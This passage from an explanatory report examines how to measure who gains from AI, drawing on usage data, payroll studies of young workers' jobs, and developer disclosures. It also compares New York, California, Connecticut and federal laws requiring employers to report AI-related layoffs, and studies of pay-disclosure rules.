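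OpenAI and Microsoft also publish usage research. OpenAI's 2025 study of ChatGPT, which also relied on automated classification, found that most messages were unrelated to work. Microsoft's diffusion reports use activity in Microsoft's own products to estimate the share of each country's working-age people who use AI. They are better than Anthropic's index for comparing access between countries, because a few heavy users cannot inflate a count of people. Like the other sources, though, they measure use rather than gains.

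### Surveys of who has adopted AI

Official statisticians and pollsters find out who uses AI through surveys. The US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey asks firms whether they use AI and publishes the answers by industry, size and state. Gallup asks employees how often they use AI at work. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) cites surveys indicating that adoption among US workers has approached 50%.

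The share of firms that use AI can differ widely from the share of workers employed by those firms. If one firm has 910 employees, nine others have ten each, and only the large firm uses AI, then 10% of firms use AI but 91% of workers are employed by a firm that does. A breakdown by firm size is more useful than either total for studying who gains, because Babina and colleagues found that most of the growth associated with AI investment went to larger firms.

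A firm that reports using AI may be an insurer that has automated all its claims or a florist who used it to draft one advertisement. Comparing the profits of firms that use AI with those that don't does not help much either, because firms that were already growing may be more likely to buy AI, and an adopter's success may come at the expense of a rival that hasn't adopted it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues urge caution about such comparisons for similar reasons.

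Adoption surveys can also miss differences in how exposed workers are to replacement. In Anthropic's survey, people estimated the share of their work that AI could do, and the estimates were about 10 percentage points lower in high-income countries than elsewhere. If these estimates are right, workers in a poor country could be more exposed to replacement than workers in a rich country with the same rate of AI use.

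### Payroll records

Payroll records show what happened to jobs and wages without relying on anyone's opinion of AI. The *Canaries* study used data from ADP, which runs payroll for US firms with more than 26 million workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed a fixed group of firms, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees, from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into fifths by exposure, an estimate of how much of the work in each job language models can take on.

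Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two fifths of jobs most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three fifths. Employment of young workers in the exposed jobs was therefore about 19% lower than if it had also grown by 10%. Older workers showed no comparable gap. Total employment at the firms studied grew by about 6%, so there is no sign of widespread job loss.

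The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people for jobs exposed to AI. Young workers in those jobs did not leave or lose them any faster than others did, so the people who lost out were mostly those who were never hired. Base pay did not adjust in the same way, and the records show no matching rise for those who were hired. Some of the gain could have gone into bonuses or shares, which base pay leaves out.

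There are signs that experienced workers gained. The researchers used Anthropic's index to separate occupations in which people mainly hand tasks to Claude (automated use) from those in which Claude mainly assists them (assisting use). For workers aged 22 to 25, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower for each standard deviation (a unit of spread across occupations) of automated use. For workers aged 41 to 49, it was about 2.4 points higher for each standard deviation of assisting use. This helps explain why Anthropic's respondents could be optimistic while young people's prospects in the same kinds of work got worse. The survey reached people who already had access to Claude and, mostly, had jobs.

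Employers describe the same pattern. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on interviews with people at 58 companies that use Claude. Neely's *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan* (2026) reports that two-thirds of these companies were hiring less because of AI, but only two described someone losing a job because their position was eliminated. One company cut the number of reviewers it planned to hire by more than 90% after an AI agent began checking documents. Layoff counts would miss nearly all of these effects. A developer's interviews with its own customers are weak evidence of how common such cuts are, but managers can estimate how many people they would have hired without AI, which payroll records don't show.

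The latest ADP figures show a modest difference in employment growth between occupations more and less exposed to AI. Richardson's *Canaries Dashboard* reports that July employment was 0.1% higher than a year earlier in highly exposed occupations and 1.1% higher in the least exposed. For workers aged 22 to 25 across all occupations, it was 1.3% lower. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) introduced the set of public indicators that includes the dashboard.

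### Did AI cause the fall in young people's jobs?

Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), two economists at Google, attribute the *Canaries* pattern to the steepest rise in US interest rates in four decades, which began in March 2022. They also argue that employment in exposed jobs began to fall months before ChatGPT came out, according to Axios' *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI* (2026). In February, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) replied in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* that interest rates affect overall employment but do not explain well why entry-level hiring in particular fell.

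Data since then favour the Stanford researchers on this point. Interest rates stopped rising in the summer of 2023, but the gap for young workers grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026. Earlier versions of the study gave headline figures of 13% and then 16%, but those were calculated differently and are not comparable with the 19%. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates, the estimated fall in young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations, relative to the least exposed, stayed at about 18 percentage points. Exposed jobs followed a different path before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic. But by November 2022 their relative position had returned to roughly its pre-pandemic level, so a return to normal does not explain the later decline.

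Education is a harder problem for the study because exposed jobs more often require a degree. If demand for young graduates fell for some other reason, the fall would look like an effect of AI. When the researchers compared occupations with similar shares of graduates, the estimate fell from 18 points to about 9. Adjusting for interest rates and remote work as well brought it to 8 points, with a margin of error that included zero. But adjusting for education may also remove part of AI's effect, because if AI is best at the kind of knowledge that colleges teach, its effect should appear in jobs for graduates. The payroll data cannot show whether it does.

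Unemployment figures do not show the same decline. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used the US government's monthly household survey to study graduates aged 22 to 25 in the summer of 2026. They expected an effect to be easiest to detect in summer, when new graduates look for work and their unemployment is highest. They found no significant rise in unemployment compared with the previous four summers, or compared with older graduates and young people without degrees. Counting graduates who wanted a job but were not looking for one did not change the result.

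The two studies may both be right. A graduate who takes a job in a less exposed occupation is missing from the exposed jobs in ADP's data but isn't unemployed. If AI had already reduced hiring in 2024 and 2025, comparing 2026 with those years would understate the total effect. Household surveys contain few people in any one age group and occupation, so failing to find a significant rise doesn't rule out a small one. The Federal Reserve summary *Young Workers’ Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure* finds that fewer young people are moving straight from outside the workforce into exposed jobs, with only a slight effect on total unemployment so far.

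It is fairly safe to conclude that the firms in ADP's data are hiring fewer young people for exposed jobs than they would have if those jobs had kept pace with other jobs. AI probably explains some of the shortfall, but the education adjustment suggests that its share could be half the headline figure or less. Even a firm estimate of the jobs lost wouldn't show who gained, because payroll records don't show whether the wages saved went to the owners, to customers through lower prices or to the developer through licence fees.

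### Putting a dollar value on AI

Choice experiments are the only source here that puts a value on users' gains. The Stanford survey described earlier, which offered people money to go without generative AI for a month, estimated the average user's gain at $124.50.

To get an average from yes-or-no answers, let *R*(*p*) be the share of people who refuse an offer of *p* dollars. Someone who values the tools at $60 refuses every offer below $60 and accepts every offer above it. The average value is therefore the area under the curve *R*(*p*), starting from zero. The researchers can estimate this area only up to their highest offer of $500. The result depends heavily on the 12% who refused that offer. Counting them at $1,000 instead of $500 would raise the average by $60 and the national total of $172 billion a year by about $83 billion.

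An experiment of this kind could show how the gain divides by income, age or occupation if it recruited enough people in each group. Comparing the groups would need care, because the amount people ask for depends on how much they need the money. A student short of money might accept $30 to give up a tool that helps with every assignment, while a well-paid manager might refuse $200 to give up one that is only convenient. The dollar figures would then show the manager gaining more, even though the tool helps the student more.

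The method also misses gains and losses that go to other people or that the question doesn't cover. An employee may value AI at work for making the day easier without counting the extra profit it brings the employer. The insurer's customers, who save an hour on each claim, would not mention that hour if asked about chatbots. Each kind of deployment therefore needs its own question and baseline.

### Company and national accounts

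Company accounts are the best source on how much money developers, deployers and investors receive, but they are less useful for working out how much of it comes from AI. Accounting rules require a listed company to break down its results by the segments its managers use to run it, and AI often spans several of them. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reports separately on Google's services, its cloud business and its smaller ventures, and AI contributes to all three. The accounts of a company that sells only AI are easier to interpret, but deployers rarely report AI as a separate item.

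A developer can also publish figures on its own workforce. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that people in junior technical jobs make up a smaller share of the company's new hires than before. By August, AI agents were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. Staff produced more code per person and closed more sales per representative. This is more than most deployers disclose, but higher output doesn't show who gained from it. For that, a reader would need to compare these figures with pay, profit and the prices that customers paid.

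Distributional national accounts divide all of a country's national income, the total its residents earn in a year, among those residents, so that the incomes of the poorest half, the richest tenth and everyone between add up to the total. The economists Thomas Piketty, Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman built a well-known version for the United States from tax records, household surveys and the national accounts. They assign the profits that companies keep to shareholders, which matters for AI because technology companies reinvest much of what they earn.

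In accounts like these, the pay rise adds to the income of the insurer's remaining staff, and lost wages reduce the income of those who left. The insurer's extra profit goes to its shareholders. The premium cut would count only through lower measured prices, and neither the time customers save nor the $172 billion in consumer surplus would count. National income also leaves out rises in share prices, as GRI's draft does.

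These accounts also cannot isolate AI's effect. If the richest tenth's share of income rose by one percentage point next year, AI might be one of many causes, along with interest rates, tax changes and the price of oil. The accounts are more useful for checking claims from other sources. If developers reported that AI's gains were spreading widely while the bottom half's share of national income kept falling, either the gains would have to be small or something else would have to be outweighing them.

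### What developers report about social impact

Developers usually publish a document with each new model, often called a model card or system card, that describes the model and gives test results. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, examined 186 of these reports and 248 sources published after release, mostly by outsiders. They looked for seven subjects: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance across groups, environmental impact, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who prepare data and moderate content. On each subject, a report scored 0 for no mention, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for concrete results with little about the method, and 3 for enough detail to understand the results.

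Developers' own reports averaged 0.77, compared with 2.64 for outside evaluations. Part of this difference probably comes from how the researchers collected the sources. They kept a developer's report in the sample even if it didn't mention a subject, but included an outside study because it had evaluated something. Even without that comparison, 0.77 is low, because a developer that vaguely mentioned every subject would score 1. Among the organisations in the main comparison, Google averaged 1.30, OpenAI 0.74 and Anthropic 0.51.

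Of the seven subjects, the one closest to the division of gains was the labour of the data workers and moderators who supply developers. Only 15 of the developers' 186 reports, about 8%, covered it. Outsiders could do little to fill this gap, because they don't know whom a developer employs or on what terms. The researchers left out inequality and wider effects on work, which depend on how people deploy a model. A developer could therefore have scored 3 on all seven subjects without publishing anything about who gains from its products. A developer with low scores may still publish work on the economy elsewhere, as Anthropic does with its index, which is separate from its model reports.

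Voluntary disclosure can also shrink, as reporting on environmental costs has. The average score for this subject fell from 2.25 in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 three years later. One of the ten people the researchers interviewed at organisations that develop models said that companies stay silent on the environment because they "don't want to make themselves look bad". Another said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Developers would judge figures on who gains from AI in the same way, and a developer with a large share of the gains would have little commercial reason to publish them.

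### Who controls the data

Developers hold the full usage records and decide what to release. In January, Anthropic (2026) published a dataset with breakdowns by country and region. Outsiders can use it to check Anthropic's calculations, but they cannot read the conversations to see whether Claude labelled them correctly. Anthropic also changes its methods as its products change, as it did in June, so a shift between two editions may reflect changes in the method as well as in the users.

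Control over usage data affects research that looks independent. *Canaries* uses the Anthropic index to distinguish automation from assistance, and describes the resulting age pattern as its most direct evidence on how AI affects jobs. If Anthropic stopped publishing the index, the researchers could not update that result. They also depend on ADP for the payroll records. Other researchers can follow the public dashboard, but they would need ADP's permission to test a different explanation firm by firm.

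Public data are easier to get but less detailed. Anyone can download the household survey that Fairlie and Wu used, so they could report on August's unemployment in September. But according to Brynjolfsson and colleagues, the main official surveys either do not collect the information needed to follow young workers in exposed jobs or have samples too small to do so. Tax offices hold better records, as the patent study showed, but governments restrict access to them.

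Some of the researchers also work for companies with a stake in the findings. Google sells AI, and its economists doubt that AI is behind the fall in entry-level jobs. Anthropic's economists have published evidence that its customers are hiring less, which may worry some readers but encourage some buyers. These interests don't make the findings wrong, but they are a reason to let more people examine the underlying records. Linking a firm's AI use to its payroll would let researchers answer more questions than they could with either record alone, but the companies that hold the records would have to cooperate.

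In the table, a dash means a source provides little or nothing on a group. The row for customers of firms that use AI has the most dashes, although customers received the largest gain in the insurer example.

| Group | Usage data | Adoption surveys | Payroll records | Choice experiments | Company and national accounts | Developers' model reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who use AI themselves | Amount and purpose of use | Number of users | – | Gain in dollars | Spending only | – |
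| Customers of firms that use AI | – | – | – | Possible, but needs separate questions | – | – |
| Workers who keep their jobs | Tasks, self-reported speed | Frequency of use | Base pay and employment | Only their personal gain | Income from all causes | – |
| People laid off or not hired | – | – | Lower hiring, cause disputed | – | Lower income from all causes | – |
| Deployers | Automated share of business use | Adoption by size and industry | Staff numbers | – | Profit from all causes | – |
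| Developers and investors | – | – | – | – | Revenue and profit | Some costs |
| Data workers and moderators | – | – | – | – | – | Working conditions, in 8% of reports |
| Households near data centres | – | – | – | – | – | Energy use, in some reports |
| Governments | – | – | – | – | Tax receipts from all causes | – |
| People in other countries | Use by country | Use by country | ADP study covers the US only | Stanford survey covers the US only | Income, where such accounts exist | – |

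## Laws that make employers report AI's effect on jobs

Payroll records can show that a firm has stopped hiring junior staff, but not why. Three US states have chosen to ask employers directly, and bills in both houses of Congress would do the same nationwide. The state laws build on the WARN notice, the advance notice of a mass layoff that larger employers must give under the federal Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification Act or a state version of it. New York has the longest record, and so far no employer there has reported AI in response.

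### New York's unticked box

In January 2025 New York Governor Kathy Hochul told the state's Department of Labor to collect more information from employers that file WARN notices. In March the department added a checkbox to the form for employers to indicate whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs. Employers that tick it must name the technology. In a little over a year, more than 160 companies filed notices and none ticked the box, according to National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026). They gave reasons such as economic conditions, the end of a contract, bankruptcy, relocation or the sale of the business.

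National figures help to judge how surprising this is. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, tracks the job cuts US employers announce and the reasons they give. In the first 11 months of 2025, employers cited AI for 4.7% of the cuts. If each of 160 New York companies had independently had a 4.7% chance of citing AI, seven or eight would probably have ticked the box, and the chance that none did would be about 1 in 2,000.

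But 4.7% is a share of jobs, and a few very large companies may account for most of the cuts that employers blame on AI. If only 1% of companies that lay people off would cite AI, there is a 20% chance that none of 160 would. The empty boxes are therefore odd, but they don't prove that companies hid anything.

### Why nobody may have ticked it

AI may not have caused these layoffs. The payroll evidence suggests that firms exposed to AI hire fewer people instead of dismissing staff, and a firm that stops hiring doesn't have to file a WARN notice. To check, an investigator could look at each company's output after the layoffs, which should have held up if AI took over the work and fallen if the company lost customers. Staffing plans from before the layoffs would also help.

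Companies may also have worried about their reputation. New York publishes WARN notices, so ticking the AI box could lead to bad headlines or a dispute with a union. The form could be compared with what the same company told investors about the same layoffs. A company that told investors AI was responsible but left the box empty has misled either them or the state, though the comparison doesn't show which. The department could learn more by promising a randomly chosen half of filers that it would publish their answers only as part of statewide totals. If that half ticked the box more often, fear of publicity was probably keeping the others from doing so.

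National Law Review points out that employers may not know what "technological innovation or automation" covers. A manager whose remaining staff now draft letters with a chatbot might not think of that as automation. Researchers could test whether the wording affects answers by showing personnel managers the same descriptions of layoffs with differently worded questions.

It is unclear whether employers have to answer the question, because New York changed the form without amending its WARN statute. If they do have to, they may not have realised it. The single checkbox adds to the problem, because an empty box can mean "no", "we don't know" or "we skipped this". *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) quotes the employment lawyer Michael Goldfarb, who told Newsweek that without clear guidance "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox". A compulsory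 choice between yes and no would at least show who had skipped the question.

Finally, some employers may have thought the question covered only layoffs caused entirely by the technology. A company that lost a big contract in the same year it bought an AI system could then leave the box empty in good faith. The department could test this by asking employers how many of the jobs they would have cut without the technology.

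Connecticut may soon provide some of this evidence at little cost. Since October 2026, its law has required employers to say whether AI played a part in a mass layoff. Some companies will lay off staff in both Connecticut and New York as part of one reorganisation and fill in both states' forms. If they answer yes in Connecticut but leave the box empty in New York, the reason is probably New York's wording or doubt about whether to answer. If they deny any link in both states, it is more likely that AI was not the cause or that they don't want to admit it was.

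### Challenger's national count

The *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) records that US employers announced 692,510 job cuts from January to November 2026. They cited AI for 142,393 of them, or 21%, according to Giella, compared with 54,694 in the same months of 2025. The 142,393 figure and New York's zero cover different places, periods and events, so comparing them does not show that New York employers are lying to the state.

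| | New York's WARN question | Challenger's count |
|---|---|---|
| Place | New York | United States |
| Period | March 2025 to spring 2026 | January to November 2026 |
| Unit | Companies that filed a notice | Jobs |
| Event | Mass layoffs in the coming months | Announced cuts, some of them years away |
| Source of the reason | A box on a state form | The employer's announcement |

The periods matter because employers began citing AI much more often in 2026. CME Group (2026) reports that they cited it for 38,579 announced job cuts in May 2026 alone, 27% of the total for the 11 months. National Law Review published its count on 18 May, too early to include most notices that might have followed those announcements.

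Challenger also counts plans that may never lead to a WARN notice. In November, Procter & Gamble said it would reduce its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. If it does this by not replacing people who leave, no state will receive a notice. CME Group advises caution with Challenger's count, partly because it doesn't separate near-term planned cuts from later ones.

Challenger's count draws on layoff data from state labour departments, so the sources overlap somewhat. A researcher could look for layoffs that appear in both and compare the recorded reasons, which would be far more informative than comparing the totals.

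An employer may have good reasons to mention AI to investors but not in a filing with the state. Investors may take a layoff attributed to AI as a sign that the company can produce as much with fewer people, which looks better than weak sales or years of overhiring. In a state filing, the same explanation could attract the attention of legislators and unions. A company can give these different accounts without saying anything plainly false. For example, it might lay off staff to free up money for data centres and describe the cuts as part of its AI strategy, although no AI does the work of the people who left.

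*AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (Human Resources Director, 2026) explains that Challenger's count relies on the reasons employers give and does not measure what caused each cut. In the same article, Elena Magrini, an economist at the labour-data company Lightcast, says that labour data do not show AI replacing workers on a large scale. The number of jobs lost to AI could still be higher than 142,393, because the count leaves out jobs that firms quietly decided not to fill, or much lower, if many companies use AI as an excuse for cuts.

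### What California and Connecticut added to layoff notices

Employers in California must give 60 days' notice before a mass layoff, a closure or a distant relocation. The law did not make them say when AI or automation was behind the decision, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. SB 951, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026, adds that requirement. The notice goes to the affected workers, the state's Employment Development Department, the local workforce board and local elected officials.

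The final text in GovBuddy's *SB 951* (2026) applies when AI or other automated technology caused the layoff "in whole or in substantial part" by replacing or automating jobs. The employer must then state how many jobs it is cutting for this reason, in which occupations and where. It must also describe the tasks it will automate and the type of system, and label the notice at the top as a technology displacement. These details are much more useful than a ticked box because a local workforce board that learns that 60 invoice clerks are about to lose their jobs to software can start looking for training courses before the clerks leave.

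The law shares a weakness with New York's form. An employer that decides AI was not a substantial cause can leave AI out of the notice without writing "no" or explaining its decision, so readers cannot tell a careful judgement from an evasion.

The thresholds also exclude many layoffs. A mass layoff is one that affects at least 50 people within 30 days, at a site that has employed 75 or more in the past year. The insurer in the earlier example, which cut 40 posts, would not have to file, and neither would a company that laid off 45 people at the same site every month.

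Legislators narrowed the bill before they passed it. An early version covered layoffs of at least 25 workers, or 25% of the workforce if that was fewer, and required 90 days' notice, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins. It applied to jobs lost "in whole or primarily" because of AI or automation. By June the threshold was 50 workers, the notice period was 60 days, and the bill covered only layoffs that technology had caused "in whole", according to Thomson Reuters (2026). Few employers would have had to report under that wording, because most layoffs have more than one cause. The final version covered partial causes again, but replaced the separate notice with questions added to the existing layoff notice.

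An earlier version of the law would also have required employers to give notice when they permanently stopped hiring for a job because of AI. The final law instead requires the Employment Development Department to report on AI and hiring by January 2028. The report may recommend such a notice, but the department could also meet the requirement by summarising existing research. Dropping the notice was a serious loss, because much of AI's effect on jobs seems to be on hiring.

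It isn't entirely clear when employers have to start. Giella gives July 2027, but the statute sets no delayed date, and California laws without one normally take effect on 1 January of the following year.

Connecticut's Public Act 26-15 requires less detail, but it applies to every federal WARN notice an employer sends the state. Since 1 October 2026, the employer must disclose "whether the layoffs that are the subject of such written notice are related" to its use of AI or another technological change, as the law firm Paul Hastings reports. The federal law applies to employers with 100 or more staff, according to Ogletree Deakins. According to an analysis in National Law Review, "related" means that technology was a contributing factor, which is a lower bar than California's "substantial part".

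Because Connecticut requires an answer with every notice, researchers will be able to calculate what share of large layoffs employers link to technology. But employers have to say only whether there is a link. A yes for a layoff of 500 people could mean that AI replaced 400 of them or five. It could also refer to a new warehouse robot or an ordinary software upgrade, because the question covers any technological change.

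### New York's annual report

New York's AI Labor Information Act would collect far more than the WARN form does. Every business that operates in the state and has more than 50 employees would report to the Department of Labor by 1 March each year, as would every listed company operating there, whatever its size. The bill, in New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the labor law* (2026), asks for three estimates of AI's effect in the previous calendar year:

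- employees who lost their jobs or had their hours cut
- employees the business hired or gave more hours
- posts that the business decided not to refill when they became vacant.

All three include effects "due in full or in part" to the use of AI. Businesses would also describe what they use AI for, how often and for how long they use it, how humans oversee it, and how they protect sensitive personal data.

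The legislature passed the bill in June 2026, by 38 votes to 22 in the Senate and 105 to 35 in the Assembly, according to The Post-Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026). Its sponsors, Senator Michelle Hinchey and Assemblymember Harry Bronson, want regular data on where AI is eliminating or creating jobs, so the state can direct its spending on training. They campaigned with unions, including the Teamsters, for the governor to sign the bill, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026).

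Hochul has until the end of the year to sign or veto the bill, according to MultiState's *New York Passes Sweeping AI Legislation Targeting Chatbots and Pricing* (2026). As of early December, there was no report that she had done either. She can also agree to sign it in return for changes that the legislature makes the following year, as she did with at least five of the 61 bills she decided in November (Clark, *Full list*, 2026).

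In the same batch, Governor Hochul vetoed a bill that would have made AI systems warn users about inaccurate answers. Campbell reports that she thought it too broad and possibly in conflict with free-speech protections (*NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*, 2026). The free-speech objection applies less directly to the jobs bill, which requires a filing with a government department and no message to the public.

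The law firm Thompson Coburn's *New York Legislature Passes AI Workforce Impact Disclosure Bill* notes that the first reports will be due on 1 March 2027 if the governor signs the bill. They will cover 2026, so businesses would have about two months after the year ends to estimate effects that many had no reason to track during it. The first figures will probably be rough, and a rise in the second year might only mean that businesses had started keeping records.

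The department would also have to fill gaps in the text when it designs the forms. The text doesn't define artificial intelligence or require that the 50 employees, or the workers who lost their jobs, be in New York. A company with two employees in Buffalo and 10,000 in Texas would have to file, and might include the Texas workers in its estimates. Unless the forms require separate figures for New York workers, the totals would not describe the state.

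Senator George Borrello, who voted against the bill, asked how anyone could know AI's effect on jobs. He gave the example of using ChatGPT to make an advertisement instead of hiring someone. This probably would not count under the bill's wording, because he would not have dismissed an employee or left an existing post empty. The same gap in the bill would keep the freelancers who lost work after ChatGPT came out from appearing in these reports.

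### The federal bill

Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced the *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (U.S. Senate, 2025) in November 2025. A matching House bill followed in June 2026 (Office of Congressman Steven Horsford, *Horsford Introduces Legislation to Protect Workers from AI-Driven Layoffs*, 2026). The Senate bill covers listed companies and federal agencies. It gives the Secretary of Labor 180 days to decide which private companies to add, taking account of their workforce, value and effect on employment.

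Within 30 days of the end of every quarter, each company would report how many people it laid off, hired or retrained because of AI, and how many recently occupied posts it decided not to fill. A layoff counts if it was "substantially due" to AI replacing or automating the person's work. The Department of Labor would publish a summary and the underlying data within 60 days of the end of the quarter. The bill provides for confidential handling of private companies' data but not of listed companies' data, so outsiders might be able to see figures for individual listed firms. New York would publish only totals, by industry, location and business size.

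Every second quarter, the department would also analyse the net effect of these changes. A net figure can understate how many people lose their jobs. If the insurer laid off 40 claims handlers and hired 10 engineers to run its AI, the net loss would be 30 jobs, but 40 people would have lost their jobs, and few of them would have become engineers.

### How the four texts compare

| | California SB 951 | Connecticut Act 26-15 | New York AI Labor Information Act | Federal Job Impacts Clarity Act |
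|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Signed September 2026 | In force for WARN notices since October 2026 | Passed June 2026, awaiting the governor | Introduced in both houses |
| Who files | Employers with 75 or more people at a site | Employers that must file federal WARN notices | Businesses with more than 50 employees, and listed companies | Listed companies, federal agencies, some private companies |
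| How often | Before each large layoff due to technology | With each WARN notice | Every year | Every quarter |
| Link to AI | "In whole or in substantial part" | "Related to" | "In full or in part" | "Substantially due" |
| Other automation | Included | Included | Not included | Not included |
| Where the answers go | Workers and officials, with summaries online | State labour department | State labour department, which publishes totals | Department of Labor, which publishes summaries and data |

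The way a law words the link between job cuts and AI can change the reported figures as much as AI itself does. Suppose the insurer believes that a fall in claims would have led it to cut 20 of the 40 posts anyway. Under New York's wording, it could report 20, which is the AI's actual effect, or all 40, since AI played some part in the cuts. Under the federal wording, it might report none if its managers thought the fall in claims was the main reason. When thousands of firms interpret the wording differently, nobody can say what the total means. Asking how many of the posts would have remained without the AI would give figures that can be meaningfully added together, although firms would still have to estimate them.

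The next table shows which changes a large listed company would have to report if it were subject to all four texts.

| What the company does | California | Connecticut | New York | Federal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lays off 40 people at one site because AI does their work | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Closes an office of 200 because AI does their work | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Closes an office of 200 to pay for AI used elsewhere | No | Unclear | Unclear | No |
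| Leaves 40 posts empty when people retire because AI does their work | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Grows without creating the 40 junior posts it had planned | No | No | No | No |
| Stops using freelancers because AI does their work | No | No | Probably not | No |

The fifth row shows the most worrying omission. New York's bill counts only posts that someone previously filled, and the federal bill counts only those occupied in the previous quarter. One of Anthropic's customers decided not to hire document reviewers. If those reviewers would have filled new posts, the company would have nothing to report under any of these texts. A growing firm could avoid hiring hundreds of people without any of them appearing in the data.

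The penalties are small and mostly concern whether employers file. California's existing law allows a fine of up to $500 for each day an employer fails to give the required notice. SB 951 does not change the penalties (Littler, *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)*, 2026) and adds no specific fine for wrongly leaving AI out. New York's bill also sets a maximum of $500 a day, or $182,500 for a full year, but the state must waive or reduce the fine if the business corrects the violation within 90 days of a warning. The fine applies to businesses that don't report, and the bill does not address estimates that are far too low. The federal bill has no penalty clause.

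Under rules like these, an employer that wants to avoid attention has little reason not to file, because it can file a low estimate. In New York, employers have filed WARN forms on time and still reported no AI effect. The new laws may therefore produce many more filings without much better evidence, unless someone compares the filings with payroll and staffing records.

### Using surveys instead

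In a March 2026 letter, US senators proposed adding questions about AI to existing federal surveys. In New York, Borrello similarly suggested that the Department of Labor could survey employers if it wanted to know how AI affects jobs. The federal bill also lets the Secretary of Labor, alone or with the Census Bureau, add the required questions to an existing survey, and lets companies comply by answering that survey.

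Surveys address several of the problems with New York's WARN form. A statistical agency can test different wordings before it chooses one, and it can promise to publish only totals, so firms have less reason to worry about bad publicity. It can also question firms of every size, including those that laid nobody off. A WARN form reaches only employers that are already cutting jobs, so even honest answers wouldn't show whether firms that use AI cut more jobs than similar firms that don't.

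A survey could also ask employers how many people do a job now, how many did it a year ago, and whether AI performs any of the work, without asking them to judge what caused the change. Researchers could then estimate AI's effect with difference-in-differences. That method has weaknesses, but it relies less on a manager's opinion or on how the company wants to look. The Census Bureau's business survey already asks firms whether they use AI, so questions about jobs could build on it.

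The main disadvantage of a confidential survey is that its results cannot be used to put pressure on a particular company or warn a particular town. A national estimate can't replace California's notice for a worker in Fresno who is about to lose a job. Surveys also have too few respondents to reveal much about small groups, such as young accountants in one state. But a well-designed survey would probably measure AI's overall effect on jobs more reliably than any of the four texts, because firms have less to lose by answering truthfully.

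### Prices, profits and wages

None of the four texts requires employers to report what happened to the money they saved by using AI. Nor do they require figures on prices, profits, the pay of remaining staff, or what laid-off workers earn in their next job. New York's bill comes closest to covering wages, because it requires a count of employees whose hours changed, and shorter hours usually mean less pay for hourly workers. But it doesn't require employers to report how many hours those employees lost or what those hours would have paid.

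New York's Department of Labor could add requirements on the "hiring and business impacts" of AI, which might include profits. The Secretary of Labor could request other information about AI's effect on jobs, which could include wages but is unlikely to include prices.

These reports would show only the 40 lost posts behind the first of the seven flows in the insurer's table, not the $2.4 million in wages. Two insurers that each replaced 40 claims handlers with the same AI system would report the same job figures, even if one cut its premiums by $0.6 million and raised its remaining staff's pay while the other kept all the savings for its owners.

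## What pay disclosure laws changed

None of the AI job-reporting laws would show how an employer shared its savings from AI, but pay disclosure laws come closer. Several countries make employers report how men's pay compares with women's, and large US companies publish how much more their chief executive earns than a typical employee. Economists have studied these rules more thoroughly than any other duty to report how a firm divides its money. Most of the main studies find that the pay gap between men and women narrowed, usually because men's pay grew more slowly.

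### How to isolate a law's effect

In 2006 Denmark passed a law that requires firms with at least 35 employees to give staff representatives statistics on men's and women's pay. To protect privacy, the figures cover only occupations in which the firm employs at least ten men and ten women. A firm with 40 staff can have at most two such occupations, and many firms that size have none. Employers can instead write an internal report on equal pay.

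A smaller gap after 2006 would not prove that the law worked, because women's education or the economy could also have changed it. Bennedsen, Simintzi and colleagues (2022), in *Do Firms Respond to Gender Pay Gap Transparency?*, dealt with this by using difference-in-differences, the method the insurer could use to compare its two claims centres. They compared firms with 35 to 50 employees, which the law covered, with firms that had 20 to 34 employees and were exempt. Let *L*₀ and *L*₁ be the average pay gap in the larger firms before and after the law, and *S*₀ and *S*₁ the gap in the smaller firms. The estimated effect is:

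effect = (*L*₁ − *L*₀) − (*S*₁ − *S*₀)

Suppose, as an invented example, that the gap fell from 15% to 12% in the larger firms and from 15% to 14% in the smaller ones. That is a fall of 3 percentage points in the larger firms and 1 point in the smaller ones, so the law's estimated effect is a reduction of 2 points. The study's actual estimate was also a reduction of 2 points, or 13% of the earlier gap, and most of it came from slower growth in men's pay. As a second test, the researchers compared the gap in firms just above and just below the cutoff and checked whether the difference changed when the law took effect.

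The comparison has the same weak points as the one between the claims centres. To judge whether the two groups would have changed alike without the law, researchers can check whether the groups did so in earlier years. Exempt firms may also react to the law. If larger firms raise women's pay and smaller firms match the raises to keep their staff, women's pay rises equally in both groups and the law appears to have had no effect on it.

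### Britain and Canada

Since 2018, employers in Great Britain with at least 250 staff have had to publish the gap between men's and women's hourly pay, as a mean and as a median. They also publish the gap in bonuses and the share of women in each quarter of the pay scale. The figures appear on the employer's website and on a government site where anyone can compare companies. In a survey before the law, only a third of firms had ever worked out their gap, and 3% had published it.

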